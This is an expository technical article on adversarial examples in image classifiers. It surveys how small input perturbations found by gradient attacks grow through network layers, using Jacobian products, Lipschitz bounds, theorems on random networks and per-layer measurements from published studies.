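# Layer-by-layer amplification of adversarial perturbations in deep networks

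## What adversarial perturbations are and how to follow them through a network

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Researchers have studied these changes most closely in image classifiers, the deep neural networks that take in a picture and return a label. Athalye's *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples* works through a typical case using Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet photo collection. The network correctly labels a photograph of a cat. The photograph has 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, and a short program then changes each of these 268,203 values by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. The altered picture looks the same to a person, but Inception v3 now gives "guacamole" a probability of about 99%.

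Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named such altered inputs "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They made barely perceptible changes to unrelated photographs that caused AlexNet, an earlier ImageNet network, to label all of them "ostrich". They also tested handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet about half still got the right label. Perturbations of about 0.06, made for the classifier being tested, reduced its accuracy to zero. The size of a change therefore matters much less than its direction, meaning which pixel values go up and which go down.

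Researchers often measure a small deviation in the early layers of a deep network and a large one near the output, but they disagree about what this pattern means. The early layers may already encode the image wrongly, or the later layers may turn a nearly correct encoding into an error.

### Layers, representations and scores

A deep network is a chain of simple steps called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and computes a new list, which is that layer's representation of the input. The representation of an input x at layer l is usually written f_l(x). Many layers in an image classifier are convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights across their input and output a weighted sum at every position. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others alone. In many networks, a residual connection adds the input of a block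 of layers to the block's output, so the block only has to compute a correction, and a deviation can travel past the block unchanged.

The last layer produces one score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The label is the class with the highest logit, and the margin is the gap between the highest logit and the second highest. If "cat" has a logit of 8.0, "dog" has 5.5, and every other class is far below, the margin is 2.5. A perturbation that lowers "cat" by 1.3 and raises "dog" by 1.3 changes the label to "dog". Raising both by 10 leaves the margin and the label unchanged.

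### How an attack finds a perturbation

An attacker works within a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), which is the largest change allowed. Most work on images applies it to each pixel value separately, so no value may change by more than ε. A common choice is 8 on the 0–255 scale, and the attack on Athalye's cat image used only 2. Other measures exist, such as the overall length of the perturbation, and results under one do not automatically carry over to another.

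To search within the budget, an attack uses the network's loss, a number that is low when the correct class gets a high probability. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, also yields the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel value. These derivatives together form the gradient, and their signs indicate which way to move each value so that the loss rises. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack with a single step:

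x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here J is the loss, y the correct label and x' the perturbed image. Every pixel value moves up or down by the full budget. In their best-known example, the budget was 0.007 on the network's own input scale, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) recounts that the network, GoogLeNet, classified the original image as a panda and the perturbed one as a gibbon.

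Goodfellow and colleagues use a weighted sum to explain why such a small step has a large effect. If a sum has n inputs and its weights have an average magnitude of m, then shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by ε·m·n. A small colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values. With an average weight magnitude of 0.01 and an ε of 8/255, changing one value shifts the sum by about 0.0003 on average, and changing all of them shifts it by about 0.96. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel; with weights of equal magnitude, they typically move the sum by about 0.017, which is about 55 times less. Deep networks often respond to small changes enough like a weighted sum for the attack to work.

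The projected gradient descent attack takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. If a step moves a pixel value outside the budget, the attack projects it back to the nearest permitted value. Athalye's program ran 100 such steps, aiming to raise the probability of "guacamole" rather than just lower that of "cat". The probability of "guacamole" was about 1.5% around the tenth step, 56% around the twentieth and 97% around the thirtieth. The result was closely fitted to that one picture and no longer worked after a rotation of 22.5 degrees. To get a version that survived rotations, Athalye had to include them in the search, with a budget of 8.

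No attack of this kind is guaranteed to find the worst perturbation in the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) examined how much this matters by restarting the projected gradient descent attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The perturbations it reached were far apart, but their losses were nearly the same. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that other attacks relying only on gradients will not do much better.

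### Adversarial training and the testing of defences

The main defence uses the attack as a source of training data. In adversarial training, each training step first perturbs the images so as to raise the loss, and then adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on those perturbed images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues write this as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

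The inner part finds the worst allowed perturbation δ of each image x, and the outer part finds the weights θ that do best against it.

They applied the method to CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8. The resulting network labelled 87.3% of clean test images correctly, 56.1% after the one-step attack and 45.8% after a 20-step projected gradient descent attack. Ordinary training had given 95.2% on clean images, so the method protected the network only partially and reduced its accuracy on clean images. Later networks do better. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) gives 73.7% for the leading adversarially trained entry on a public ranking, at the same budget and under a stronger set of attacks.

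The spread between 56.1% and 45.8% for a single network shows how much a robustness figure depends on the attack used to measure it. The gap can be much wider when a defence adds a new component. An oblivious attack ignores the defence, while an adaptive attack makes full use of knowledge about it. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) placed a denoiser, a network that cleans the image, in front of Inception v3. Some of their attacks used full knowledge of the classifier but none of the denoiser. They call these attacks "white-box", which usually means the attacker has complete knowledge of the system, but concede in a footnote that "oblivious" is the accurate term. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes past defences that did well against weak attacks but failed against stronger ones, including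 13 that one team circumvented with adaptive attacks. It counts adversarial training among three classes of defence that have held up.

### Measuring the deviation at a layer

To follow a perturbation through a network, an experimenter runs the clean image x and the perturbed image x' separately and compares the two representations at every layer. Raw distances are hard to compare, since one layer may output a few hundred numbers and another several hundred thousand. Liao and colleagues therefore divide by the size of the clean representation:

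E_l = ‖f_l(x') − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

This is the relative perturbation level at layer l. The double bars stand for a measure of size, which in their paper is the sum of the absolute values. Suppose a layer outputs three numbers, (2, 0, 3) for the clean image and (2.2, 0.1, 2.8) for the perturbed one. The absolute differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, which add up to 0.5. The clean representation has size 5, so the relative perturbation level is 0.5 / 5 = 0.1, or 10%. Using Euclidean length instead would give about 8%, so curves from different papers are comparable only if they use the same measure.

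A related quantity is the gain, the factor by which a layer or stack of layers enlarges or shrinks a given small change. The relative level can rise even when the gain is 1. For example, if the next layer keeps the deviation at 0.5 but cancels most of the clean signal, reducing its size from 5 to 1, the relative level jumps from 10% to 50%. A rise in the relative level may therefore reflect a growing deviation, a shrinking signal, or both.

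### Two accounts of the error

According to the encoding account, the error is already present in what the early layers extract from the image. The perturbation changes patterns that the network uses as evidence for a class, and the later layers output the class that the changed evidence supports. In one version, these patterns are non-robust features, which predict the label in the training data but which a small perturbation can reverse.

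The amplification account attributes the error to later layers, which enlarge a small deviation in a nearly correct early representation until it exceeds the classification margin. Liao and colleagues take this view, describing a perturbation that is negligible at the pixel level but that the network progressively amplifies into a wrong prediction.

Where to fix the network depends on which account is correct. If the problem is the encoding, the network has to extract different information from images, but if the problem is amplification, it may be enough to make only the later layers less sensitive. Both problems can also occur together, as when an early layer picks up a slightly misleading pattern and later layers amplify it.

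### Three ways to tell them apart

A displacement test uses the relative perturbation level to measure how far each layer's representation has moved. Substantial movement in the early layers would favour the encoding account, while slight early movement followed by steady growth would favour amplification. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because some growth towards the output is expected under either account. The budget keeps the change to the image small, and the attack searches for the change that most disturbs the final scores. Random noise of the same size is a useful comparison because it passes through the same layers but was not selected for its effect.

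A readout test checks whether the correct class can still be recovered from a layer. The standard tool is the linear probe, introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). A probe is a simple classifier that predicts the label from weighted sums of one layer's activations. It is trained while the network stays fixed. Probes do better at deeper layers even on clean images, so a fair test compares clean and perturbed images at the same layer. If the correct class can still be read from a deep layer, the earlier layers cannot have lost it. *FACM* (2022) argues that this is usually the case, and uses classifiers attached to intermediate layers to correct the network's final answer.

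In a repair test, the experimenter corrects one layer, leaves the others unchanged, and checks whether the right label returns. In a plain chain of layers, everything after layer l depends only on the representation at layer l, so overwriting it with the clean one always restores the original label, wherever the fault lies. It is more informative to retrain the layer's weights, or to damp the deviation there without access to the clean image. In a residual network, the experimenter can also restore only what one block adds and leave the deviation that bypasses the block. A repair confined to the late layers should be able to succeed on the amplification account, but it should be difficult on the encoding account, because the late layers would have only the faulty encoding to work from.

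These tests can disagree about the same network and image because the relative perturbation level measures the size of a perturbation but not its direction. In the clean representation (2, 0, 3) from before, suppose the first number is the score for "dog" and the third is the score for "cat". If a perturbation changes the representation to (2, 5, 3), the relative level is 100% and the label is still "cat". If it changes the representation to (2.6, 0, 2.5), the level is only 22% but the label becomes "dog". A displacement test would therefore score the first change as about 4.5 times worse than the second, even though only the second changes the label.

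Another weakness of probes is that a class can be readable at a layer without having much influence on the output. A probe has its own weights, and the network's later layers may rely on other parts of the same representation. Probe results also depend on what the attack targeted. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked the final output, the correct class stayed readable until the last few layers, but when they attacked the probe at a single layer, that probe's accuracy fell to zero. The first result supports the view that this particular perturbation did its damage in the late layers. It leaves open whether the early layers are robust, because the attack was not designed to fool the probes.

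Repairing a layer can correct the network's output even if that layer did not cause the error. For example, late layers can learn to discount a misleading pattern that originated in earlier layers, which would look like a cure for amplification. Removing the entire deviation from an early layer works whether the misleading pattern originated there or later layers amplified a small deviation, since nothing is left to amplify. Removing only part of it is more informative, because if most of the early deviation is gone and the wrong label persists, the later layers must still respond strongly to the small part that remains.

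## How a small change can grow from layer to layer

Each layer of a network enlarges some changes to its input and shrinks others. Whether an adversarial perturbation grows or shrinks as it passes through the network depends on how large these gains are, and on whether a change that one layer enlarges reaches the next layer in a direction that it also enlarges.

### The first-order rule

Most layers multiply their input by a matrix of weights W, add a constant list of numbers b (the bias), and apply an activation function φ, such as ReLU, to each entry of the result:

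f_l = φ(W_l f_{l−1} + b_l)

Now let the input to this layer change by a small amount δ_{l−1}. The bias is the same for the clean and the perturbed input, so it drops out of the difference. The matrix turns the change into W_l δ_{l−1}, and the activation function multiplies each entry by its own slope at the clean value. With those slopes on the diagonal of a matrix D_l, the change in the layer's output is

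δ_l ≈ D_l W_l δ_{l−1}

The matrix D_l W_l is the Jacobian of the layer, meaning the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming*, apply this step layer after layer and obtain the change at layer l as a product of Jacobians acting on the change δ_0 to the image:

δ_l ≈ D_l W_l · D_{l−1} W_{l−1} · … · D_1 W_1 · δ_0

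The rule is "first-order" because it uses the slopes at the clean image and ignores how the perturbation changes them. In a ReLU network every slope is 0 or 1, so the rule is exact until the perturbation pushes some unit's input across zero. Balda and colleagues point out that the neglected terms can dominate when the product of Jacobians sends a perturbation to zero. Gradient-based attacks search for the opposite case, a large product, but their perturbations are often big enough to switch many units on or off, so the projected gradient descent attack recomputes the gradient after every step.

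### Gain depends on direction

Any matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that it maps to perpendicular output directions, scaling each by its own factor. These factors, called singular values, are the gains for those directions, and the largest of them is the largest gain the matrix has for any input. For a change in any other direction, the matrix scales the component along each of these directions by that direction's singular value. The length of the output is the square root of the sum of the squares of the scaled components, and dividing it by the length of the original change gives the gain.

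Consider a chain of three linear layers, each acting on 10,000 numbers. Every layer doubles the component along one direction, which is the same in all three layers, and halves the components along the other 9,999. The clean signal has size 1 and lies along one of the halved directions. The table tracks two perturbations of size 0.01, one along the doubled direction and one in a random direction.

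| | Clean signal | Change in the doubled direction | Relative level | Random change | Relative level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.01 | 1% |
| After layer 1 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 4% | 0.0050 | 1.0% |
| After layer 2 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 16% | 0.0025 | 1.0% |
| After layer 3 | 0.125 | 0.08 | 64% | 0.0015 | 1.2% |

A random change of size 0.01 is spread over all 10,000 directions, so its component in the doubled direction is typically only 0.01/√10,000 = 0.0001. Three layers enlarge that component to 0.0008 and shrink the rest to 0.00125, which gives a total size of √(0.0008² + 0.00125²) ≈ 0.0015. Testing this network with random noise would therefore show almost no growth.

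The aligned change grows 64-fold relative to the signal because it grows by a factor of 8 while the signal shrinks by a factor of 8. Doubling all the weights would give per-layer gains of 4 for the aligned change and 1 for the signal. The signal would then keep its size, random changes would nearly keep theirs, and the aligned change would grow from 0.01 to 0.64. A network can therefore preserve the size of typical changes and still greatly amplify changes in one direction.

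With more layers, even a random change grows noticeably, because its small aligned component eventually outweighs the rest. After five layers, the random change reaches about 10% of the signal and the aligned change reaches about 1,000%. The ratio between them approaches 100, the square root of the number of dimensions.

### Why multiplying the maximum gains overstates the growth

In this example, every layer doubles the same direction. Suppose instead that three layers act on two numbers. Layers 1 and 3 double the first number and halve the second, and layer 2 does the reverse. A change of 0.01 in the first number becomes 0.02, then 0.01, then 0.02, while the same change in the second becomes 0.005, then 0.01, then 0.005. Each layer has a maximum gain of 2, so the product of the three maximum gains is 8, but the maximum gain of the whole chain is only 2.

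The same problem affects a well-known bound on how much a network can amplify a change in its input. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number L such that the distance between two outputs is never more than L times the distance between the two inputs. Szegedy and colleagues observed that a network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. For AlexNet, they calculated upper bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. The product of these bounds is about 793,000.

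A small bound would rule out small adversarial perturbations. If a change of Euclidean length r can move the logits by at most L·r, it can reduce the margin by at most √2·L·r. With a margin of 2.5 and L at 793,000, the bound guarantees the label only against perturbations shorter than about two millionths, which is too short to be useful in practice. Szegedy and colleagues stress that a large bound does not show that adversarial examples exist.

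*On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) illustrates how loose the bound is. For the convolutional layers of another trained copy of AlexNet, the product of the layers' bounds was about 2,510, while the largest singular value of the actual Jacobian product over 500 photographs was 1.44. Among a million random pairs of photographs, the largest ratio of output distance to input distance was 0.0073. This ratio is a poor guide to the effect of adversarial perturbations, because two different photographs are far apart and the difference between them rarely follows the most sensitive direction of either.

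The paper gives two reasons why the product is too large. First, the preceding layers may be unable to produce the direction that a layer stretches most, as in the two-dimensional example. Second, ReLU and pooling tend to bring representations closer together. Replacing ReLU with a function that leaves every number unchanged raised the largest ratio between photographs from 0.0073 to 0.091.

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, estimate how much this misalignment loosens the product bound. The bound is exact only if each activation layer maps the most stretched output direction of one weight matrix onto the most sensitive input direction of the next. ReLU can only keep entries or set them to zero, so its ability to do this is limited. If the two directions are random and each matrix has one dominant singular value, every activation layer lowers the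 achievable gain by a factor of about π. For five weight matrices, with four activation layers between them, the bound would be about 100 times too high. This case is idealised, and training could align the directions. Scaman and Virmaux also proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a two-layer ReLU network, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

Some evidence suggests that training produces a pattern like the one in the 10,000-dimensional example. In *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to separate two classes of points in a plane. As they added layers, the largest singular value of the Jacobian product levelled off near the boundary between the classes, while the next one shrank exponentially. They attribute the levelling off to the task, which requires the output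 to change by about 1 over the short distance between neighbouring points of different classes and doesn't need a higher gain. The pattern faded in wider networks, so its strength depends on the architecture as well as the task.

### Many small changes can add up in one layer

Goodfellow and colleagues' weighted-sum example shows that large effects do not require many layers. If n inputs have weights of magnitude m and each input changes by at most ε, the sum can shift by ε·m·n. This shift is the product of the perturbation's length, ε√n, and the gain in the direction of the weights, m√n. More inputs therefore help an attacker by raising the gain and by allowing a longer perturbation within the same limit per pixel.

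Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on logistic regression, which is a single weighted sum followed by a function that turns it into a probability. Their model told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. A perturbation with a budget of 0.25, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99%. Under the same attack, a classifier for all ten digits with no hidden layers misclassified 99.9% of images, compared with 89.4% for a deeper network. A perturbation this large is visible, but people can still read the digits.

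Szegedy and colleagues also needed perturbations of similar size to fool a linear digit classifier (0.062) and a network with two hidden layers (0.058). If amplification over many layers were the main cause in these models, the linear classifier should have been much harder to fool. Goodfellow and colleagues even see depth as a possible remedy, because a linear model responds equally strongly everywhere, whereas a network with a hidden layer can represent a function that is flat around each training image and still changes between classes.

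This linear explanation fits with growth across layers. Near a given image, the product of the layers' Jacobians acts as one large weight matrix. As the linear explanation describes, thousands of tiny pixel changes add up in one row of that matrix, and the gains of the individual layers help determine the size of the row's entries.

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes its central assumption. A ReLU network is linear within each of many regions of its input space, and the 2019 paper uses an exact method to find where a straight line through that space crosses from one region to another. Lines in the direction of the one-step gradient attack crossed significantly more regions than lines in random directions. The paper concludes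 that adversarial directions are unusually nonlinear and that the assumption is therefore false.

The finding shows that a clean image and its adversarial version lie on different pieces. It is weaker evidence against approximate linearity, because neighbouring pieces can have almost the same slope. The linear explanation requires the gradient to change little, relative to its size, between the clean and the perturbed image, and counting pieces does not measure that change.

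### What common layers do to gain

ReLU never enlarges the distance between two inputs, since its slope is 0 or 1. It can still raise the relative perturbation level by removing part of the signal. For example, the clean values (3, −4) have Euclidean length 5, so adding 0.3 to the first value gives a relative level of 6%. ReLU turns the clean values into (3, 0), which has length 3, and leaves the change at 0.3, so the level rises to 10%.

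Max-pooling keeps only the largest number in each small window of a representation. Szegedy and colleagues say it never enlarges the distance between two representations, but this requires windows that do not overlap. If windows overlap, one changed number can appear in several outputs. Average pooling replaces each window with its mean. Changes with random signs partly cancel, but changes with the same sign do not, so average pooling reduces random noise more than it reduces a coordinated perturbation.

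Normalisation layers rescale a representation and can increase gain considerably. Szegedy and colleagues examined contrast normalisation, which divides a representation x by (c + ‖x‖²)^γ, where c is a small constant and γ lies between 0.5 and 1. The maximum gain is c^(−γ), which is 10 when c = 0.01 and γ = 0.5, and the gain is closest to this maximum for representations near zero. Layer normalisation, common in newer networks, rescales each representation to a standard size. If it followed every layer of the 10,000-dimensional example, it would restore the signal to about 1 each time and roughly double the deviation. The deviation relative to the signal would be almost the same at each layer as without normalisation, but the deviation itself would grow from 0.01 to roughly 0.64.

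A residual block computes f + s·F(f), where F is the block's branch of layers and s is a scale factor. Its Jacobian is the identity matrix plus s times the Jacobian of the branch. If the branch's maximum gain is g, the block's gain lies between 1 − s·g and 1 + s·g. When s·g is below 1, the block cannot reduce a deviation to zero, and growth is slow unless the branches of many blocks add to the deviation in the same direction.

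### Noise at every layer and the depth laws

The effect of depth is easier to calculate for random errors than for attacks. *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks* (Tarawneh, 2026) studies the errors caused by storing a network's numbers with only a few bits. It models them as independent random noise, proportional to the typical size of the values, added to every weight matrix and every activation entering a matrix multiplication, but not to the input image. It measures the amplification G, the size of the change in the network's predictions divided by the noise level.

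Independent errors add in squares, so G² is a sum of one contribution per place where noise enters. If each contribution reaches the output with the same relative strength, a network of D layers obeys

G² = G₀² + κ·s²·D

Here G₀² is the part that does not depend on depth, κ is a constant for a given architecture, and s is the residual scale factor, which is 1 in a network without residual connections. Without residual connections, G should eventually grow as the square root of depth. If s shrinks as 1/√D, G should stay constant. Normalising the input of each residual branch has nearly the same effect, because the main path grows from block to block while each branch adds an amount of fixed size.

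Tarawneh summarised the measurements with an exponent ρ, where G is proportional to D^ρ. The last column shows the change in G that ρ implies when depth quadruples.

| Network | ρ | Factor for four times the depth |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, no residual connections | 0.55 | 2.1 |
| Fully connected, residual, s = 1/√8 | 0.29 | 1.5 |
| Fully connected, residual, s = 1/√D | −0.06 | 0.9 |
| Convolutional, no residual connections | −0.03 | 1.0 |
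| Convolutional, residual, s = 1 | 0.09 | 1.1 |
| Convolutional, residual, normalised branch inputs | −0.03 | 1.0 |
| Vision transformer, normalised branch inputs | −0.06 | 0.9 |
| GPT-2 language models, 12 to 48 layers | −0.57 | 0.5 |

The fully connected networks follow the law closely. Most of the trained convolutional networks and vision transformers (image classifiers that process a picture as a sequence of patches) show no growth or a slight decline, even where the law predicts an increase. In the GPT-2 family, the deeper models are also wider, so depth alone may not explain the fall. The networks Tarawneh trained himself were small.

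These exponents concern numerical precision and do not measure robustness to attacks. In the formula, amplification grows with depth because noise enters at more places, even if no single deviation grows on its way to the output. The noise also has no preferred direction, and direction affects how much a deviation grows. For example, a network might have 64 residual blocks, s = 1/8, and a gain of 1 in every branch for the deviation it receives. If the branches return changes in unrelated directions, the squared size of the deviation grows by a factor of 1 + 1/64 per block, which makes the deviation about 1.6 times as large by the end. If every branch returns its change in the direction of the incoming deviation, the deviation itself grows by a factor of 1 + 1/8 per block, or about 1,900 in total. Scaling the branches by 1/√D therefore prevents large growth when the changes are unrelated,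 but not when they align with the deviation.

### Adversarial perturbations in random networks

Networks with random weights show what happens when training has not singled out any direction. Theorems about them are usually for networks with a single output, whose sign gives one of two classes. In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) study fully connected ReLU networks without biases. They draw the weights independently from a normal distribution, scaled so that signals keep roughly the same typical magnitude throughout the network.

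For such a network, the output f(x) equals the inner product of the gradient ∇f(x) with the image x. The gradient points in a random direction, and in d dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given image. The output is therefore only about 1/√d of what it would be if the two were aligned. A step along the gradient is fully aligned with it, so a step of roughly 1/√d of the image's length is enough to reverse the output's sign. The difficult part of the proof is showing that the gradient hardly changes during this step, even though some ReLU units switch on or off.

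Bartlett and colleagues prove that, for any fixed input and with probability at least 1 − δ, a step along the gradient reverses the sign with a relative size of at most

c · √(log(1/δ) / d)

The depth must stay fixed as the width grows, and the constant c increases exponentially with depth. The cat photograph has 268,203 pixel values, so 1/√d is about 0.2%. This figure only illustrates the scaling, because it leaves out the constant and the proof requires layers far wider than any real network's.

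The proof also shows that, as the widths grow, the deviation caused by this perturbation becomes a vanishing fraction of the clean representation at every hidden layer. Yet the output changes sign without shrinking, which is a relative change of at least 200%. This happens because the final layer reduces a long list of numbers to one, which cancels most of the clean signal but keeps the deviation. The layer's gain is not unusual. A plot of the relative perturbation would stay close to zero and then jump at the output, and a reader could easily mistake the jump for strong amplification.

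Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove a similar result for convolutional networks. With probability at least 0.95, a single gradient step of bounded length reverses the sign of the output. For images whose pixel values are mostly not close to zero, the step's length is again about 1/√N of the image's length, where N is the number of input values. The result requires constant depth, layers that do not widen too quickly, and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU but allows smooth versions of it.

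The argument rests on three facts that hold with high probability. The output is at most some constant a, the gradient has length at least C, and within a distance of 2a/C the gradient changes by at most C/3. The gradient's length therefore stays at least 2C/3 along the path. Following the gradient downhill for a distance of 2a/C then lowers the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than enough to reach zero.

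Daniely and Mehalel examine a random convolutional layer with sufficiently fewer outputs than inputs. Such a layer sends some input directions to zero. Its singular values for the remaining directions probably all lie between two positive constants that do not depend on the size of the image. No direction has a very large gain, yet small adversarial perturbations still exist. They therefore do not require a single exceptional direction like the one in the 10,000-dimensional example.

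An earlier theorem, from *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025), does not use gains or gradients. It applies to networks with odd activation functions, meaning that φ(−z) = −φ(z). Only the first layer has to be random and convolutional, and the later layers can have any depth or width. Rotating the input is then equivalent to drawing new weights for the first layer. At least half of all rotated versions of an image give a positive or zero output, and at least half give a negative or zero one. In high dimensions, almost every point in such a space lies close to any set that fills half of it, so the original image almost certainly has a near neighbour whose output has the opposite sign. However, the relevant dimension is the number of channels per position, and the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a colour image,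 which has only three.

Bartlett and colleagues show, however, that a sufficiently wide random ReLU network whose depth is at least the cube of the input dimension is probably almost constant, with the same sign for every input. Such a network has no adversarial examples, but it is useless as a classifier. Each wide random layer reduces the angle between representations, so two inputs at right angles are about 71 degrees apart after one layer and about 60 degrees after two.

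Practitioners commonly choose a network's initial weights so that typical signals neither grow nor fade, because this makes training easier. The theorems show that this does not protect against adversarial perturbations. A random change typically moves the output √d times less than the worst change of the same length, so a network can be robust to ordinary noise and still be easy to attack.

To first order, robustness depends on the ratio of the margin to its gradient. Under this approximation, Balda and colleagues derive that if each pixel can change by at most ε, the label can change only when ε is at least the margin divided by the sum of the margin's absolute derivatives. If the margin is 2.5 and the absolute derivatives add up to 400, the smallest sufficient ε is 0.00625 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.6 on the 0–255 scale. Training changes both the margin and the gradient, and Bartlett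 and colleagues leave open whether trained networks remain as nearly linear as the random ones they start from.

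## What measurements inside trained networks show

The term "error amplification effect" comes from a measurement that Liao and colleagues made on Inception v3. They computed the relative perturbation level at successive layers for 30 randomly chosen adversarial images and, as a control, for images with Gaussian noise. The attack that produced the adversarial images took four gradient steps against Inception v3 and two other ImageNet networks together, with a budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale. The adversarial deviation grew progressively through the network, and at the top layer it was much larger than the deviation from noise. Even after a denoiser had removed much of the adversarial perturbation from the pixels, the remainder grew almost as large by the top layer as the full perturbation had.

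The noise control rules out a shrinking clean signal as the cause of the gap, because a shrinking signal would raise both curves alike. The evidence is still thin, since it comes from one network, one attack and 30 images. A gap at the top layers is also expected, because the attack targeted the output. The gradual rise is more informative, because a jump at the last layer alone would have fooled the network just as well.

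Such curves usually start at a few percent. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) measure attack strength by the relative Euclidean distance between the clean and perturbed pixels, and their main comparisons use an average distance of about 6%.

### How the measure shapes the curve

Absolute distances between representations depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Multiplying the weights and biases of one ReLU layer by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 changes no predictions, because ReLU passes the factor of 10 through and the next layer cancels it. But the distance between the clean and perturbed representations at the rescaled layer becomes ten times as large, so a plot of absolute distances would show a steep rise at that layer and a steep fall after it.

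The relative perturbation level avoids this problem because the clean representation grows by the same factor. The cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the clean and perturbed representations, also avoids it because it ignores their lengths. But both measures can shrink when the same number is added to every logit, even though this leaves the probabilities unchanged. If a perturbation changes the logits from (2, 1) to (1, 2), the relative level in Euclidean length is 63% and the cosine distance is 0.20. If all the logits are 10 higher, so that they change from (12, 11) to (11, 12), the two measures fall to 8.7% and 0.004, although the label still flips and the probabilities are the same as before.

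*Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs* (2019) tracked perturbed images through five convolutional classifiers after a denoiser had cleaned them. The denoiser reduced the perturbation, but the classifiers still lost accuracy. The Euclidean distance, normalised for size, stayed small until the last layer and then rose sharply, while the cosine distance often grew earlier and vanished at the last layer. The choice of measure therefore affects whether the amplification appears to happen in the last layer or in the middle of the network. Cosine distance cannot have vanished entirely for images whose label changed, because logits that point in the same direction give the same label. A large component common to both sets of logits, as in the example above, could have made it very small.

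### Ratios for individual channels

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, looked for the operations that cause perturbations to grow. Their main network was VGG-16, a chain of 13 convolutions with ReLUs and a final classifying layer, which they trained on CIFAR-10. They treated each channel of a layer (the output of one convolutional filter at all positions) as one neuron. For each channel, they divided the sum of absolute deviations by the sum of absolute clean values, and averaged this "sensitivity ratio" over images and channels.

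Under the projected gradient descent attack, the ratio of the deviation's size to the clean output's size increased from one convolution to the next. The table gives this ratio for the last four convolutions and the ReLUs that follow them, in a normally trained network and an adversarially trained one.

| Layer | Normal training, budget 1 | Normal training, budget 8 | Adversarial training, budget 1 | Adversarial training, budget 8 |
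|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 10 | 0.47 | 1.18 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| ReLU 10 | 2.14 | 9.96 | 0.57 | 2.52 |
| Convolution 11 | 0.65 | 1.42 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| ReLU 11 | 4.26 | 9.12 | 0.68 | 3.22 |
| Convolution 12 | 0.83 | 1.54 | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| ReLU 12 | 5.43 | 20.59 | 0.48 | 4.05 |
| Convolution 13 | 1.08 | 1.88 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| ReLU 13 | 7.36 | 15.83 | 0.82 | 8.24 |

The ratio rises at every ReLU and falls at every convolution. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ReLU layers amplify the error and convolutions counteract this. That conclusion is hard to accept as it stands, because a ReLU can raise a relative measure only by removing signal, and a ratio computed channel by channel is very sensitive to this. For example, if a channel has the clean values (−2, −1, 0.1) and a perturbation adds 0.3 to the last one, the ratio before the ReLU is 0.3/3.1, or about 10%. The ReLU sets the two negative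 values to zero, which raises the ratio to 0.3/0.1, or 300%, although the deviation is still 0.3. Deep layers have many channels that are nearly inactive for a given image, and a few of these can dominate the average. The next convolution mixes them with strongly active channels, so the ratio falls again.

The ratio grows less when convolutions are compared only with other convolutions. Between convolutions 10 and 13 of the normally trained network, it grows by a factor of 2.3 at a budget of 1 and 1.6 at a budget of 8. Growth is probably smaller at the larger budget because the ratio is near its upper limit. If the total size of a channel's output stays the same, its ratio cannot exceed 2, and 1.88 is already close to that. This limit could also explain why an eightfold increase in budget raises the ratio at convolution 13 by a factor of only 1.7 in this network but 6 in the adversarially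 trained one. Zhang and colleagues instead suggest that the intermediate layers of the normally trained network remove noise.

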